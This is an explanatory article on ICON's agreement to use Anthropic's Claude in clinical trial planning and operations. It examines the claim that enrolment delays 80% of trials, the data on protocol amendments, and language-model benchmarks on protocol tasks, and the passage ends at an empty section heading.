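# Anthropic's agreement with ICON to use Claude in clinical trials

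## The agreement and the work it covers

A clinical trial tests in people whether a treatment works and how safe it is. Drug makers often hire outside companies to run their trials, and ICON, based in Dublin, is one of the largest. On 28 July 2026 ICON announced a "multi-year" collaboration with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude is a large language model, trained on text, that can read, write and reason over documents. ICON plans to use it to help design trials, choose participating hospitals and spot problems in trials under way. Some ICON staff will also get access to Claude for their own work.

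ICON employed about 40,200 people in 55 countries at the end of June 2026. Edgeman's *What Icon (ICLR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue that year at just over $2 billion. ICON's ten biggest clients accounted for 40% of revenue in the second quarter, according to AllMind AI's *ICLR Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the 30 July results call.

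### One trial, from protocol to final analysis

Suppose a small biotechnology company has a pill for chronic kidney disease. Earlier trials in a few hundred people suggested that the pill slows the loss of kidney function and showed which dose people tolerate. The company now has to demonstrate the benefit in a phase III trial, a large comparison against a placebo or the usual treatment. Regulators weigh the result when they decide whether to approve the drug. Because the company owns the drug and pays for the trial, it is the trial's sponsor.

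The sponsor's doctors and statisticians begin by writing the protocol, the document that fixes the trial's question, eligibility rules, procedures and analysis. Their protocol calls for 900 adults. A computer will randomly assign half to the pill and half to a placebo, and everyone will give blood every three months for two years. The eligibility rules exclude people who recently had a heart attack, take certain medicines or have kidneys that are already close to failing. Each rule protects patients or makes the comparison cleaner, but it also reduces the number of people who can join.

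The sponsor's forty employees are too few to run a trial in a dozen countries, so it pays a contract research organisation (CRO) to plan and run it. The CRO's planners work out which countries and hospitals could supply 900 such patients, which the industry calls feasibility. They choose 120 sites, which are hospitals or clinics where staff recruit, treat and observe patients. Each site must recruit seven or eight patients.

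Study start-up comes next and covers the work between a final protocol and a site's readiness to enrol patients. The CRO negotiates a contract and a budget with every hospital, ethics committees and regulators review the protocol, and site staff train. Hospitals finish at different times, and if one spends five extra months on its contract, the trial goes without that hospital's patients during that time.

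At an open site, a nurse prescreens patients by searching medical records for people who may qualify. A doctor explains the trial to them, and those who consent take tests to determine whether they are eligible. Eligible patients then enrol in the trial. If 110 patients have enrolled after six months and the plan called for 200, the CRO can open more sites. The sponsor can also relax an eligibility rule, but that requires an amendment, a formal change to the approved protocol, which often goes back to the ethics committees and regulators for review.

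During this time, the CRO's staff carry out clinical monitoring, which means checking that sites follow the protocol, protect patients and record data correctly. After the last patient's last visit, data managers resolve the remaining errors and lock the database. Statisticians then run the analysis specified in the protocol at the outset, and the sponsor submits the results to regulators.

The 2025 revision of the international guideline on good clinical practice replaced "CRO" with the wider term "service provider" and "subjects" with "trial participants", according to ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), a summary from an association of clinical research professionals. The industry still uses "CRO", which ICON expands as "clinical research organisation".

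A CRO also controls only part of what a trial costs. Barry Balfe, ICON's chief executive, told analysts in July that rising trial costs come much more from healthcare prices, especially in the United States, than from CROs' own charges. He gave the price of an MRI scan as an example. Using an AI model to speed up the CRO's paperwork does not lower that price.

### What ICON announced

The centre of the agreement is Orbis, ICON's own platform of AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model carries out several steps of a task, using tools and data sources. With Anthropic's support, ICON will develop four capabilities in Orbis, and it describes all four as "production" capabilities, meaning software for live trials. Each has a place in the kidney trial:

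- Site intelligence and study planning. ICON will put Claude's reasoning behind OneSearch and OnePlan, its tools for choosing sites and judging feasibility. OneSearch draws on ICON's and the industry's data about sites' capability, experience and performance, as Enterprise Ireland, the Irish state's agency for exporters, described it. This is the choice of the 120 hospitals.
- Predictive intelligence. Orbis is to detect enrolment risks in real time across active studies. In the kidney trial, a useful warning would come well before month six, when the shortfall had already reached 90 patients.
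- Protocol optimisation. ICON wants to apply AI to protocol design and scenario modelling, so that a sponsor could compare a strict eligibility rule with a looser one before anybody approves either. The stated aims are fewer amendments and a faster start-up.
- Ecosystem integration. The sponsor's own employees would be able to consult ICON's insights from inside Claude, within their own company's systems.

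The Next Web's *Anthropic spent a year buying biology talent* called the last of these "the strategically odd one" because a CRO's advantage lies in its private knowledge of trials, and ICON will now offer that knowledge through another company's product. It looks less odd given how ICON already works. Balfe said ICON does some of its client work in the clients' systems and some in its own, and that the hard part is getting data and insights to the people on both sides who need them. The risk to ICON's advantage depends on how much of its knowledge clients can extract through Claude, which ICON has not published.

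Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Ireland, the UK and northern Europe, said the barrier to getting medicines to patients faster is too often "operational, not scientific". White gave enrolment as the main example of what the collaboration could address, claiming that it causes delays in up to 80% of trials. It is a little surprising, then, that none of the four capabilities searches medical records for eligible patients. The planned tools would affect enrolment indirectly, through the protocol's rules, the choice of sites and earlier warnings.

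On the July call, Balfe described uses of Claude beyond those in the press release. He said that SmartDraft, the tool ICON uses to draft its contracts with sites, "will now have a Claude back end", as will a range of back-office functions. In the kidney trial, Claude would therefore work on the 120 hospital contracts, a task not included in the four capabilities.

The agreement is "multi-year", with no number of years specified, and neither company disclosed financial terms, as The Next Web noted. ICON also did not state how many licences it is buying, which versions of Claude it will use, what improvement it expects on any measure or when any of the four capabilities will go live. Michael Ryskin, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Balfe on the call when the collaboration might produce results and how those might affect the business. Balfe answered at length about strategy but gave no date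 or sum.

Companies often keep prices private, but the missing targets and model versions matter more. Without a target or a starting figure, ICON could keep its promise to "reduce amendments" with a fall of any size over any period, which makes the result hard to judge. The missing model versions matter to anyone who has to test the software. Anthropic's most capable model in October 2025 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by January 2026 the company was presenting Claude Opus 4.5 as its latest. A phase III trial that runs for several years will outlast many such releases, and ICON's tests of one version do not establish how the next will behave.

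The Next Web was more favourable, writing that the announcement describes a deployment, while most companies' AI announcements describe an ambition. That is fair to say of the products, since ICON named a Claude product for each broad group of staff, but it gives the rest of the announcement too much credit.

### How many of ICON's 40,200 employees get Claude

The figure of 40,200 in news of the agreement is ICON's total headcount, not a count of expected Claude users. It comes from the standard company description at the end of the press release, which had given 40,100 employees in a different announcement a month earlier. The Next Web came close to treating the figure as the number of users when it wrote that "40,200 employees make it a substantial test" of whether AI can free staff for better work.

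ICON promised to deploy Claude across the organisation "through a targeted, role-based rollout". Developers get Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. "Knowledge teams" get Claude itself, and scientific and clinical teams get Claude Science, an application for researchers. ICON did not say that every employee gets one of these, so its headcount is only an upper limit on the number of users. The actual number is unclear because ICON did not define "knowledge teams". The term could cover a few departments or, since so much of the company's work consists of documents and data, most of the staff.

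Balfe's remarks two days later suggest the smaller end. He told investors that ICON saw no value in "enterprise licensing of generic applications", and later in the call he spoke against "wanton adoption of generic technologies rolled out to 40,000 people". His reason was cost. He had heard many companies, including drug makers, complain that they were using too many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies usually charge) and getting too little in return. He wanted the models built into specific tasks, and gave the example of Meridian, a set of agents for the employees who monitor sites.

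These remarks fit awkwardly with ICON's announcement on 22 June 2026, five weeks before the Anthropic one, that it had named Microsoft a preferred technology partner and was "expanding Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat to every employee". Copilot is Microsoft's general AI assistant for office work, and giving it to the entire staff looks very much like an enterprise licence for a generic application. On the call Balfe mentioned Copilot only in passing, among "other productivity tools", and said the Microsoft partnership was mainly about putting ICON's records into one consistent store from which AI models can draw. Claude was to be the "intelligence layer" on top. Taken together, the two agreements most likely mean that everyone at ICON gets a general assistant from Microsoft, while Claude goes into the trial software and to selected roles.

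Anthropic also sells Claude on broader terms. Bristol Myers Squibb, a large American drug maker, signed an enterprise-wide agreement with it in May 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Icon inks Anthropic partnership to deploy Claude into clinical trials*, so ICON's narrower wording was probably deliberate.

The Microsoft agreement also makes it harder to tell which gains come from Claude. In June ICON described Orbis as a platform that speeds up study design through protocol optimisation and scenario modelling, and that detects risks in running trials in real time. In July it used nearly the same phrases for some of the capabilities it would develop with Anthropic. Some of this software evidently existed, or was being built, before ICON brought in Claude, and in June ICON had kept the option of using "other frontier models" besides Microsoft's services. Balfe reported in October that several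 of ICON's AI tools had shortened its work, but one group of agents among them had been running since February. A gain in Orbis therefore does not necessarily come from Claude, and an employee may be working faster because of Copilot.

### Anthropic's earlier work in the life sciences

Until 2026, Anthropic aimed its life-science products mostly at the laboratory. Its first, *Claude for Life Sciences*, came out in October 2025 and linked Claude to bench research tools such as Benchling's electronic notebooks and 10x Genomics' single-cell data. Anthropic named clinical coordinators and regulatory staff among the intended users and mentioned drafting study protocols and consent documents, but the evidence it offered came from biology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test named Protocol QA, compared with 0.79 for people, but the protocols in that test are laboratory procedures, so the score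 doesn't measure how well Claude handles clinical trial protocols.

Anthropic also bought Coefficient Bio in April 2026. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* described Coefficient as a startup of about six people that used AI in drug discovery, but had no confirmation of the deal from either company at the time. The price of more than $400 million in stock comes from a letter that one of Coefficient's investors wrote to its own backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). Anthropic also hired Google DeepMind's John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold.

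The Next Web saw a contradiction between this record and White's remark about operational barriers. That criticism is partly fair, but it overlooks a step Anthropic took in January. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported on 11 January that the company was moving beyond preclinical research into trial operations and regulatory work. Anthropic connected Claude to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and to Medidata, a supplier of trial software. Medidata's feasibility customers could then let Claude read past enrolment figures and the performance of individual sites. Anthropic also released a sample skill, a packaged set of instructions, for drafting trial protocols. Claude was therefore already doing some of what ICON wants, on another company's data, half a year before the agreement. ICON adds its own records and the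 staff who act on them.

Claude Science fits the agreement least well. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (Anthropic, 2026), published four weeks before the ICON announcement, describes a beta version with ready-made tools for genomics, proteomics and the analysis of chemical structures. Its early users were designing tissue-targeting medicines, writing long reviews of neuroscience papers and studying the genetics of brain tumours. Scientists in ICON's laboratories, which test biomarkers and analyse blood samples, may well find a use for it. Employees who visit hospitals to check consent forms and patient records have much less need for features such as three-dimensional protein display, and ICON has not explained what its clinical teams will do with the product.

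## Does enrolment delay 80% of trials?

Pip White claims that the barrier is "far too often" operational and that enrolment delays up to 80% of trials. These claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. For example, if 80% of trials enrolled their last patient a week late, enrolment would delay most trials but hold back hardly any medicines.

The headline in The Next Web attributed the view that the bottleneck isn't science to Anthropic's "newest partner", ICON. That view came from White, who works for Anthropic. Barry Balfe, who spoke for ICON in the same press release, didn't express it. According to the line below the headline, enrolment delays hold up as many as 80% of "them", which reads as 80% of ICON's own trials, but White was talking about trials in general. ICON published the figure without a source, and "up to" makes it nearly impossible to refute,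 because any smaller share also fits.

### Where the figure comes from

The number is at least 28 years old. *Recruiting Human Subjects* (2000), an investigation by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports in an endnote that nearly 78% of trials miss their sponsors' enrolment deadlines. The earliest known source, which the endnote cites, is a chapter by Harper and Moench in a 1998 statistical sourcebook from PAREXEL, a CRO. The endnote does not give the number of trials, when they ran or how late a trial had to be to count, so the 78% may include trials that missed their deadlines by only a day.

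Two years later, PharmaVoice's *The Patient Pipeline* (2002) printed a breakdown by length of delay from CenterWatch, a Boston company that surveys the trial industry. It showed 8% of studies enrolling ahead of schedule, 14% on schedule, 22% less than a month late, 44% one to six months late and 12% later still. The three late groups add up to 78%, and more than a quarter of those trials were less than a month late. The total matches the older figure, so the chart may rest on the same data. It also came without a sample size or dates.

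Later writers changed the figure as they repeated it. The text of the PharmaVoice article contradicts its own chart by stating that 81% of trials were delayed "at least one to six months" and another 5% for longer. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Good Recruitment Practice = Patient Pull* (2003) credited CenterWatch with "more than 80 percent". Relias Media's *CR organizations bring subject recruitment to new, creative levels* gave the CenterWatch figure as about 80% of trials delayed by at least one month, but the 2002 chart shows only 56% that late. Matthew Kibby of BBK Worldwide, a patient recruitment firm, wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that more than 76% of phase II and III studies enrol over 90 days late, and cited a 2004 report from Thomson Medstat. That claim is far more serious than the original and is inconsistent with the chart.

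Later sources repeated the number without its date. *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research* (2021), a journal article, repeats both the 80% and the garbled 81%. Medidata's *Insights on Clinical Trial Enrollment* (2022) introduced the 80% with the word "currently". In May 2025 Ramita Tandon of the pharmacy chain Walgreens presented it at a Washington meeting of the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by the US drug regulator and Duke University. Tandon's slide, in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), lists its sources as available "upon request".

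White's wording also attributes the delays to enrolment, but the surveys behind the figure are inconsistent about the main cause. When CenterWatch asked about causes in 2003, the most frequent answer was recruitment. By 2005 it was contract and budget negotiations, according to *Sites, sponsors need to reduce time spent on clinical trial agreements* (2006).

### Comparing enrolment with the plan

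Companies' own records are better evidence than surveys. Ten drug makers and two CROs gave the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, data on 151 phase II and III trials from 2008 to 2010. Ken Getz of the Tufts group reported in *Enrollment Performance* (2012) that 53% of the trials took longer than planned to complete enrolment, and one in six trials took more than twice as long as planned.

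Getz explained that CenterWatch's numbers were higher because it asked sites how late they perceived their trials to be. In a recent round, they had answered upwards of 90%. But Getz thought 53% was probably too low, because the companies could not always tell when they had moved a deadline after an amendment, and a trial that meets a revised deadline appears to be on time.

*89% of trials meet enrollment, but timelines slip, half of sites under-enroll* (2013), Tufts CSDD's own summary of this result, says timelines are "typically extended to nearly double their original duration". That cannot be true of the typical trial if 47% finished on time. Getz's distribution is more useful because it separates the trials that ran slightly over from those that took twice as long as planned.

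By 2020 the Tufts group had found nearly the reverse of the 80% claim. Powers (2020), in *Trial recruitment, retention improved but drop-outs persist in late studies*, reported that 77% of trials in the group's newer study enrolled fully on or ahead of schedule. Applied Clinical Trials' *Drug Developers Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* attributed the improvement to a decade of effort by drug developers. Sponsors may also have begun to allow more time. According to the Tufts figures that Getz presented at the CTTI meeting, the average phase III trial took 1,017 working days from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit in 2011–2015, and 1,063 in 2016–2020. Those days include treatment as well as enrolment, so they can't confirm this, but longer plans would explain how trials became more punctual without becoming shorter.

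The newest figures, by contrast, suggest that delays are growing. Bain's *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities*, a 2026 survey of 120 people who work in trials, found that the share of trials running at least 20% late had risen from 44% before 2020 to 54%. Recruitment, site activation and amendments were the leading causes. These figures are respondents' estimates for the whole timeline, so a trial that enrolled on time but was delayed for another reason can count as late for Bain and on time for the Tufts group. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) cited a 2026 industry report in which enrolment took 14.9 months in 2024 and 16.3 months in 2025, a rise of about six weeks that doesn't depend on how long enrolment was planned to take.

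The Next Web's remark about "the eighteen months a trial loses waiting for patients" looks wrong. The site cited no source, and eighteen months is longer than the entire enrolment period in the 2026 report.

*Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* examined 2,542 randomised surgery trials in a public registry and found that only 20.4% finished within the time planned. That leaves nearly 80%, but the match with White's figure is mostly a coincidence, because companies sponsored just 413 of these trials and the count includes late finishes from any cause. The median delay was 9.1 months for industry trials and 13.2 months for the rest.

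*Success and failure factors of patient recruitment for industry-sponsored clinical trials* comes closer to White's claim because it asked what caused each delay. The researchers interviewed people who had worked on 34 company trials in the Nordic countries. Thirteen ran late, and recruitment was the main reason in nine, or 26% of the total. In the other four, the interviewees blamed a slow ethics committee, slow sites or late delivery of the drug. Thirty-four trials are too few to give a rate for the industry, but the study shows that the figure can be much lower when researchers count only delays caused by enrolment.

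### Why a share of late trials says little about lost time

In a hypothetical group of ten trials, each planned to enrol in 12 months, two finish enrolling on time, five finish one month late and three finish 12 months late. Eighty per cent are late, and the median delay is one month. The mean delay is 4.1 months because the three latest trials account for 36 of the 41 months lost.

Suppose a CRO buys software that eliminates the delay in the five slightly late trials. The share of late trials falls from 80% to 30%, but the mean delay falls only from 4.1 months to 3.6. If the software instead halves the delay in the three worst trials, the mean falls to 2.3 months. The second product is much more valuable, even though it leaves White's statistic at 80%.

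Some published counts partly avoid this problem by setting a threshold. Wu and Runkel's *Exploring Clinical Trial Delays*, an analysis from the data company Citeline, counted only trials whose primary completion date had moved back by more than six months. It found steep annual increases in such delays in most disease areas between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. A threshold excludes trivial delays, but a trial delayed by seven months still counts the same as one delayed by three years.

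Lateness also depends on the deadline. The investigators who spoke to the HHS Office of Inspector General in the late 1990s complained of "unrealistic" targets and blamed business staff for taking over decisions from clinicians. One said that studies which used to take a year and a half to enrol were now supposed to take three months. If such a study enrolled in nine months, it would be six months late despite enrolling twice as fast as before. Sites also promised too many patients because they expected to lose the contract if they gave a low estimate.

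### What a day of delay costs

Vendors often follow the 80% figure with a cost for each day lost, which combines the expense of keeping the trial open with lost sales. In the 2002 PharmaVoice article, John Yee of the recruitment consultancy BBK Healthcare put the expense of keeping a trial open at about $40,000 a day. Sales are lost because a drug's patent starts to run before its clinical trials begin, so a longer trial leaves less time on the market before cheaper copies arrive. Researchers at the consultancy McKinsey estimated this loss at $800,000 a day for a niche medicine and up to $5.4 million a day for a blockbuster, according to the same article.

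Newer data point to much lower sales losses. At the CTTI meeting, Tandon's slide put the daily impact of recruitment and retention delays at up to $8 million. Getz's slides at the same session showed average daily sales of $4.0 million for drugs launched in 1992–1999 and $0.8 million for those launched in 2016–2022. A year before the meeting, Getz had urged the industry to discard the old estimates, according to *Tufts: Toss out the old drug development delay estimates* (Landenberger, 2024).

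Even $0.8 million a day overstates the expected loss while a trial is enrolling, because many of the drugs will never go on sale. In the Tufts data, sponsors seek approval for 58% of drugs that enter phase III. Multiplying the two figures gives about $0.46 million a day, or $14 million for a month's delay. The true figure is lower still, because regulators reject some drugs and sales are not profit. A sponsor with a likely blockbuster can reasonably use a far higher number, but should base it on that drug's own forecast.

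### Is the barrier operational or scientific?

White's broader claim concerns speed, so it helps to see where the time goes. Getz's slides divide trials from 2021–2024 into three stages, with these average lengths in working days:

| Stage | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Final protocol to first patient's first visit | 204 | 208 |
| First patient's first visit to last patient's last visit | 882 | 1,113 |
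| Last patient's last visit to locked database | 58 | 62 |

A phase III trial therefore takes a little over five years, and the middle stage takes up four-fifths of that time. The Tufts group calls this stage "enrollment", which is misleading because the stage lasts until the last patient has finished treatment and follow-up.

Suppose the sponsor of the kidney trial allows 18 months to enrol its 900 patients. The last person to join must give blood samples for two years, so the middle stage lasts 42 months. If better site choice and earlier warnings cut enrolment by a third, to 12 months, the stage takes 36 months, 14% less. Those six months would matter to a patient whose kidneys are failing. But software can't shorten the two years of follow-up unless the sponsor finds a scientific reason to accept an earlier measure of benefit.

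Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, similarly divided delays into informational, operational and biological ones at an Anthropic event in June 2026 (MedCity News, 2026). He expected AI to bring informational delays close to zero and reduce operational delays significantly. He said biological delays, the time experiments take in cells, animals and people, make up about 60% of the timeline and are something "we're stuck with".

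Narasimhan also estimated that AI could cut the time to approval from roughly 12 years to seven or eight, which looks like a best case. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent figure, which amounts to 7.2 of the 12 years and leaves 4.8 for everything else. Reaching eight years would mean eliminating five-sixths of that remainder, and reaching seven would take a cut larger than the remainder itself.

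Anthropic has not been consistent about this. At the launch of its first life-science product in October 2025, its head of life sciences, Kauderer-Abrams, said that AI could not speed up clinical trials (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nine months later, White called trial enrolment a problem "well suited" to Claude. The two statements are compatible if Kauderer-Abrams meant the time a drug takes to act and White meant the waiting before and after.

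The case against White's emphasis is that most drugs fail. For 2014–2021, the Tufts group found that 63% of drugs moved from phase I to phase II, 31% from phase II to phase III and 58% from phase III to a submission. So of 100 drugs that enter phase I, 63 reach phase II, about 20 reach phase III and 11 reach a regulator. About eight are approved, compared with 12 in 2005–2013. The biggest loss is in phase II, which usually gives sponsors their first good evidence of whether a drug works in patients. The share of drugs that get through phase II has fallen from 41% in the 1990s.

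More than half of the new drugs that fail in phase III fail because they do not work well enough, and roughly one in six because they are not safe enough. Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 Looks at the Science, Setbacks and Systems* (2026) lists recent examples. Novo Nordisk's oral semaglutide missed the main goal of two large Alzheimer's trials in late 2025, and in January 2026 the cancer drug epcoritamab did not significantly improve overall survival in a late-stage blood cancer study. Faster enrolment would have produced the same results sooner. Narasimhan conceded that AI has largely not solved the problem of choosing the right biological target, which is behind many such failures.

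People who regard trials as the main bottleneck can reasonably reply that an earlier failure frees money and patients for the next drug. Some trials also end without an answer because they cannot find enough people. *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* examined 282 registered trials. Of the 71 that failed, 20 listed low recruitment as the reason. That is 28% of the failures and 7% of all the trials, and it may be an undercount, since another 20 had no stated reason. Other trials finish with too few patients and can miss a real benefit as a result. In the surgery registry, 613 completed trials fell short of their enrolment target, by a median of 31%.

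Slow enrolment also seems to be the largest single cause of delay inside trials, although the numbers are as old as the 80%. In the 2002 PharmaVoice article, McKinsey attributed 85% to 95% of all days lost during trials to slow enrolment. In the inspector general's endnotes, slow enrolment accounts for only 25% of delays in drug development as a whole. These figures differ in roughly the same way as White's two claims. Slow enrolment can cause most of the delay in a trial and still account for a modest part of the years a medicine takes to reach patients.

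White's claim is strongest for the eight or so drugs in 100 that work and win approval. Patients wait for these drugs while hospitals sign contracts and nurses search records, and a CRO can shorten that wait. For the other 92, the barrier is usually scientific, and the ICON agreement isn't meant to change which drugs work.

Eligibility rules are also both an operational and a scientific cause of delay. Nearly everyone the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed named overly restrictive rules as one of the biggest barriers to enrolment, and a frequent complaint was that sponsors wanted patients who "simply don't exist". Sponsors had scientific and commercial reasons for the rules, since a small benefit is easier to prove in a narrower group of patients. Bain described a similar shortage in 2026, with more trials competing for fewer eligible patients, many of whom already do well on existing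 treatment. A CRO can find eligible patients faster, but only the sponsor can widen the eligibility rules.

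## Writing a protocol that needs fewer amendments

Sponsors decide who may join a trial, and ICON hopes that "protocol optimisation" will help them decide well the first time. The company has not explained how the software will work. The AI tools listed on ICON's website find sites, draft site contracts and track outcome measures, but none drafts a protocol. A tool that fits ICON's description would have to turn the protocol into structured data, compare it with past trials, estimate how many patients each eligibility rule excludes, simulate alternatives and draft new text for people to review.

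### How often protocols change

For the latest Tufts amendment study, in 2022, 16 drug makers and CROs supplied records of 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reported that 76% of the protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in the group's 2015 study. The companies picked protocols at random and coded the data themselves, according to *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Getz, 2023). They agreed to call an amendment substantial if it changed the protocol worldwide and needed approval inside the company and then from a regulator and an ethics committee.

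Getz's slides at the CTTI meeting show the increase by phase:

| Phase | Share amended, 2015 study | Share amended, 2022 study | Mean number, 2015 study | Mean number, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 52% | 67% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| II | 77% | 89% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| III | 66% | 82% | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The overall mean in the 2022 study was 3.3 amendments per protocol, but 2,188 amendments across 950 protocols average only 2.3. Excluding the quarter of protocols that had no amendments raises the average to about 3, so the published means probably cover only amended protocols.

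Protocols also became more complicated. The same slides show that the average phase III protocol went from 31 eligibility criteria and 187 procedures in 2015 to 35 criteria and 301 procedures in 2025. Amendments are similarly common in publicly funded research. In 2021/22, Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*.

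The usual cost figures come from a Tufts analysis published in 2016. According to CenterWatch, it found a median direct cost of $141,000 for a substantial amendment in phase II and $535,000 in phase III. *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) gives "up to $1 million" for phase III and also cites Tufts, so its figure is probably the top of a range. In a 2011 Tufts study, the mean cost was about $454,000 and the median was $72,300, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Diagnosing Protocol Amendment Experience to Drive Clinical Trial Performance*. A few amendments therefore account for most of the cost, and a tool that prevents many inexpensive ones may save little.

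An amendment now takes an average of 260 days to reach its last ethics approval. In one passage, Getz counts these days from when the company saw the need for a change, and in another from its final internal approval, so anyone who compares a trial with this benchmark should try both. Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the study, but sites work from different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days, and some suspend enrolment while they wait.

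Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016) put the extra time at three unplanned months per amended trial. In Getz's newer comparison, the stage from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit took nearly three times as long in amended trials as in the others. But the amended trials were also larger and more complex, and would have taken longer anyway.

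### Which amendments a sponsor could avoid

Companies in the 2022 study judged 23% of their amendments avoidable. The share was about a third in the 2011 study and nearly half in the 2016 analysis. The Tufts scheme classes amendments to fix poor recruitment as avoidable, but not those that a regulator requests.

These shares limit what ICON can promise. If 23% of amendments are avoidable, software that prevented all of them would lower the average for an amended phase III trial from 3.5 to 2.7. If nearly half are avoidable, the average could fall to just under two. Preventing 0.8 of an amendment would save about $430,000 at the 2016 median cost. That is less than one day of the expected sales calculated earlier for an average phase III drug, so the software has to save time to be worth much.

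The 23% may well be too low, because the companies classified their own amendments and the line between the categories is blurry. CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* listed regulators' requests and shifts in trial strategy as by far the most common reasons for amendments in 2022, whereas new safety data was the most common in 2010. Some of the 2022 amendments may have been avoidable, since a sponsor chooses its own strategy and a regulator may ask for a change because the first draft was poor.

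STRIVE-ON, a trial of an infused drug for bleeding around the brain, had a draft of that kind. Its sponsor sent the first version to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in April 2023 and amended it twice before enrolling the first patient in September. The first amendment simplified endpoints (the measures by which a trial judges a drug) that had been "extremely poorly defined", according to *Description of STRIVE-ON Study Protocol*. It also matched the eligibility rules to the drug's existing prescribing information. A careful reader could have caught both problems in April. The sponsor later clarified its definition of low blood pressure in response to questions from the sites.

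Early amendments like these are common. In the 2022 study, sponsors made 22% of substantial phase III amendments before the first patient's first visit, up from 15% in the 2015 study. People in the industry told Getz that companies' haste was partly to blame. These amendments are the best target for ICON's software, because new patient data can't have caused them.

Many other changes are plain corrections. The cancer surgery trial S1316 made 133 changes in 37 submissions over five years. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* classed 91 of the changes as clarifications, including 48 that were purely editorial, and only ten as responses to slow enrolment. A language model could plausibly have caught many of the 48. But that might not have reduced the number of submissions much, since one submission can carry several changes.

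Software can't predict a new safety finding. If patients on the kidney pill develop dangerous potassium levels, the sponsor has to amend the protocol to protect patients, by adding blood tests or excluding people at risk. Reducing the total number of amendments is therefore a poor goal by itself, because a sponsor could also do it by putting off necessary changes.

### Turning the protocol into data

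A protocol is a text document, and a program can't test its rules until someone converts them into data fields. The kidney trial's rule excluding patients with a recent heart attack would become an event and a time window, such as 90 days. The schedule would become a grid that links each visit to its procedures.

The grid is already useful for finding contradictions. Cole and Thurmond reported that sites often find that a protocol's main text conflicts with its schedule or footnotes, which leads to more questions and repeated budget negotiations. Software could also link each procedure to the endpoint it supports and flag procedures that support none. Tufts and TransCelerate, an association of drug makers, examined 105 protocols. TransCelerate's *Optimizing Data Collection* reports that nearly a third of the procedures and data in phase II and III were non-core or non-essential.

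Current models do only part of this conversion well. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 91% of the activities in a set of protocols but only 20% of the encounters, roughly the visits. Claude Opus 4.6 found 85% of the activities and none of the encounters. The zero score may partly reflect the test's strict matching. Even so, a system that extracts a blood test but not its visit can't determine whether the schedule matches the text, so ICON would need people to check the grid before relying on calculations based on it.

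### Learning from past trials

ICON could compare a draft with earlier protocols and see which kinds of rules their sponsors later changed. In *AMEND++*, Das, Beigi and colleagues (2026) tested a basic version of this idea on 161,970 drug trials in the American registry. They trained models to predict from the first version of the eligibility rules whether the sponsor would amend them.

The best model reached an AUROC of 0.71, meaning that, given one amended and one unamended trial, it would rate the amended one as riskier 71% of the time. It classified 66% of the test trials correctly, a modest improvement over the 54% that always guessing "no amendment" would have achieved. The prediction covers the rules as a whole, so it doesn't identify which one a sponsor should change. ICON could probably do better, because these were small, older language models and ICON has information that the public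 registry lacks, such as the questions sites asked and the reasons patients failed screening. However, it has published no test.

Old protocols are also poor examples for new ones. In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose the statistical design used to find the right dose in early cancer trials. These trials used to look for the highest dose patients could tolerate, but under an FDA initiative called Project Optimus, sponsors now have to weigh benefit as well as harm. Most recorded designs are therefore unsuitable as examples, and a language model that imitates them will design trials around the old aim.

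Tang and colleagues therefore built reference answers for 617 trials from a decision tree that experienced statisticians use. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5, and scored them by balanced accuracy, which gives each type of design equal weight so that a model can't do well by always naming the most common one. The models averaged 0.23 when given only a basic description of the trial, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.15. When given the details from the protocol, further facts that experts would infer, and the decision tree, the models averaged 0.73 and Claude scored 0.76.

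The last condition favors the models, because the reference answers come from the same tree. But the tree also helped when the models had to infer the missing facts themselves, raising the average from 0.31 to 0.55. A typical error was to assume that a trial combining a new drug with a standard one had to find doses for both, although doctors already knew the standard drug's dose. ICON would do better to build its specialists' decision steps into the software than to ask Claude for a design without them.

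Eligibility rules can spread by imitation too. The share of cardiovascular trials that exclude people with chronic kidney disease rose from 66% to 79% over twenty years, according to *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026). A model that learned from those protocols would probably suggest the exclusion again, even for a drug that poses no risk to the kidneys.

### Counting the patients each rule excludes

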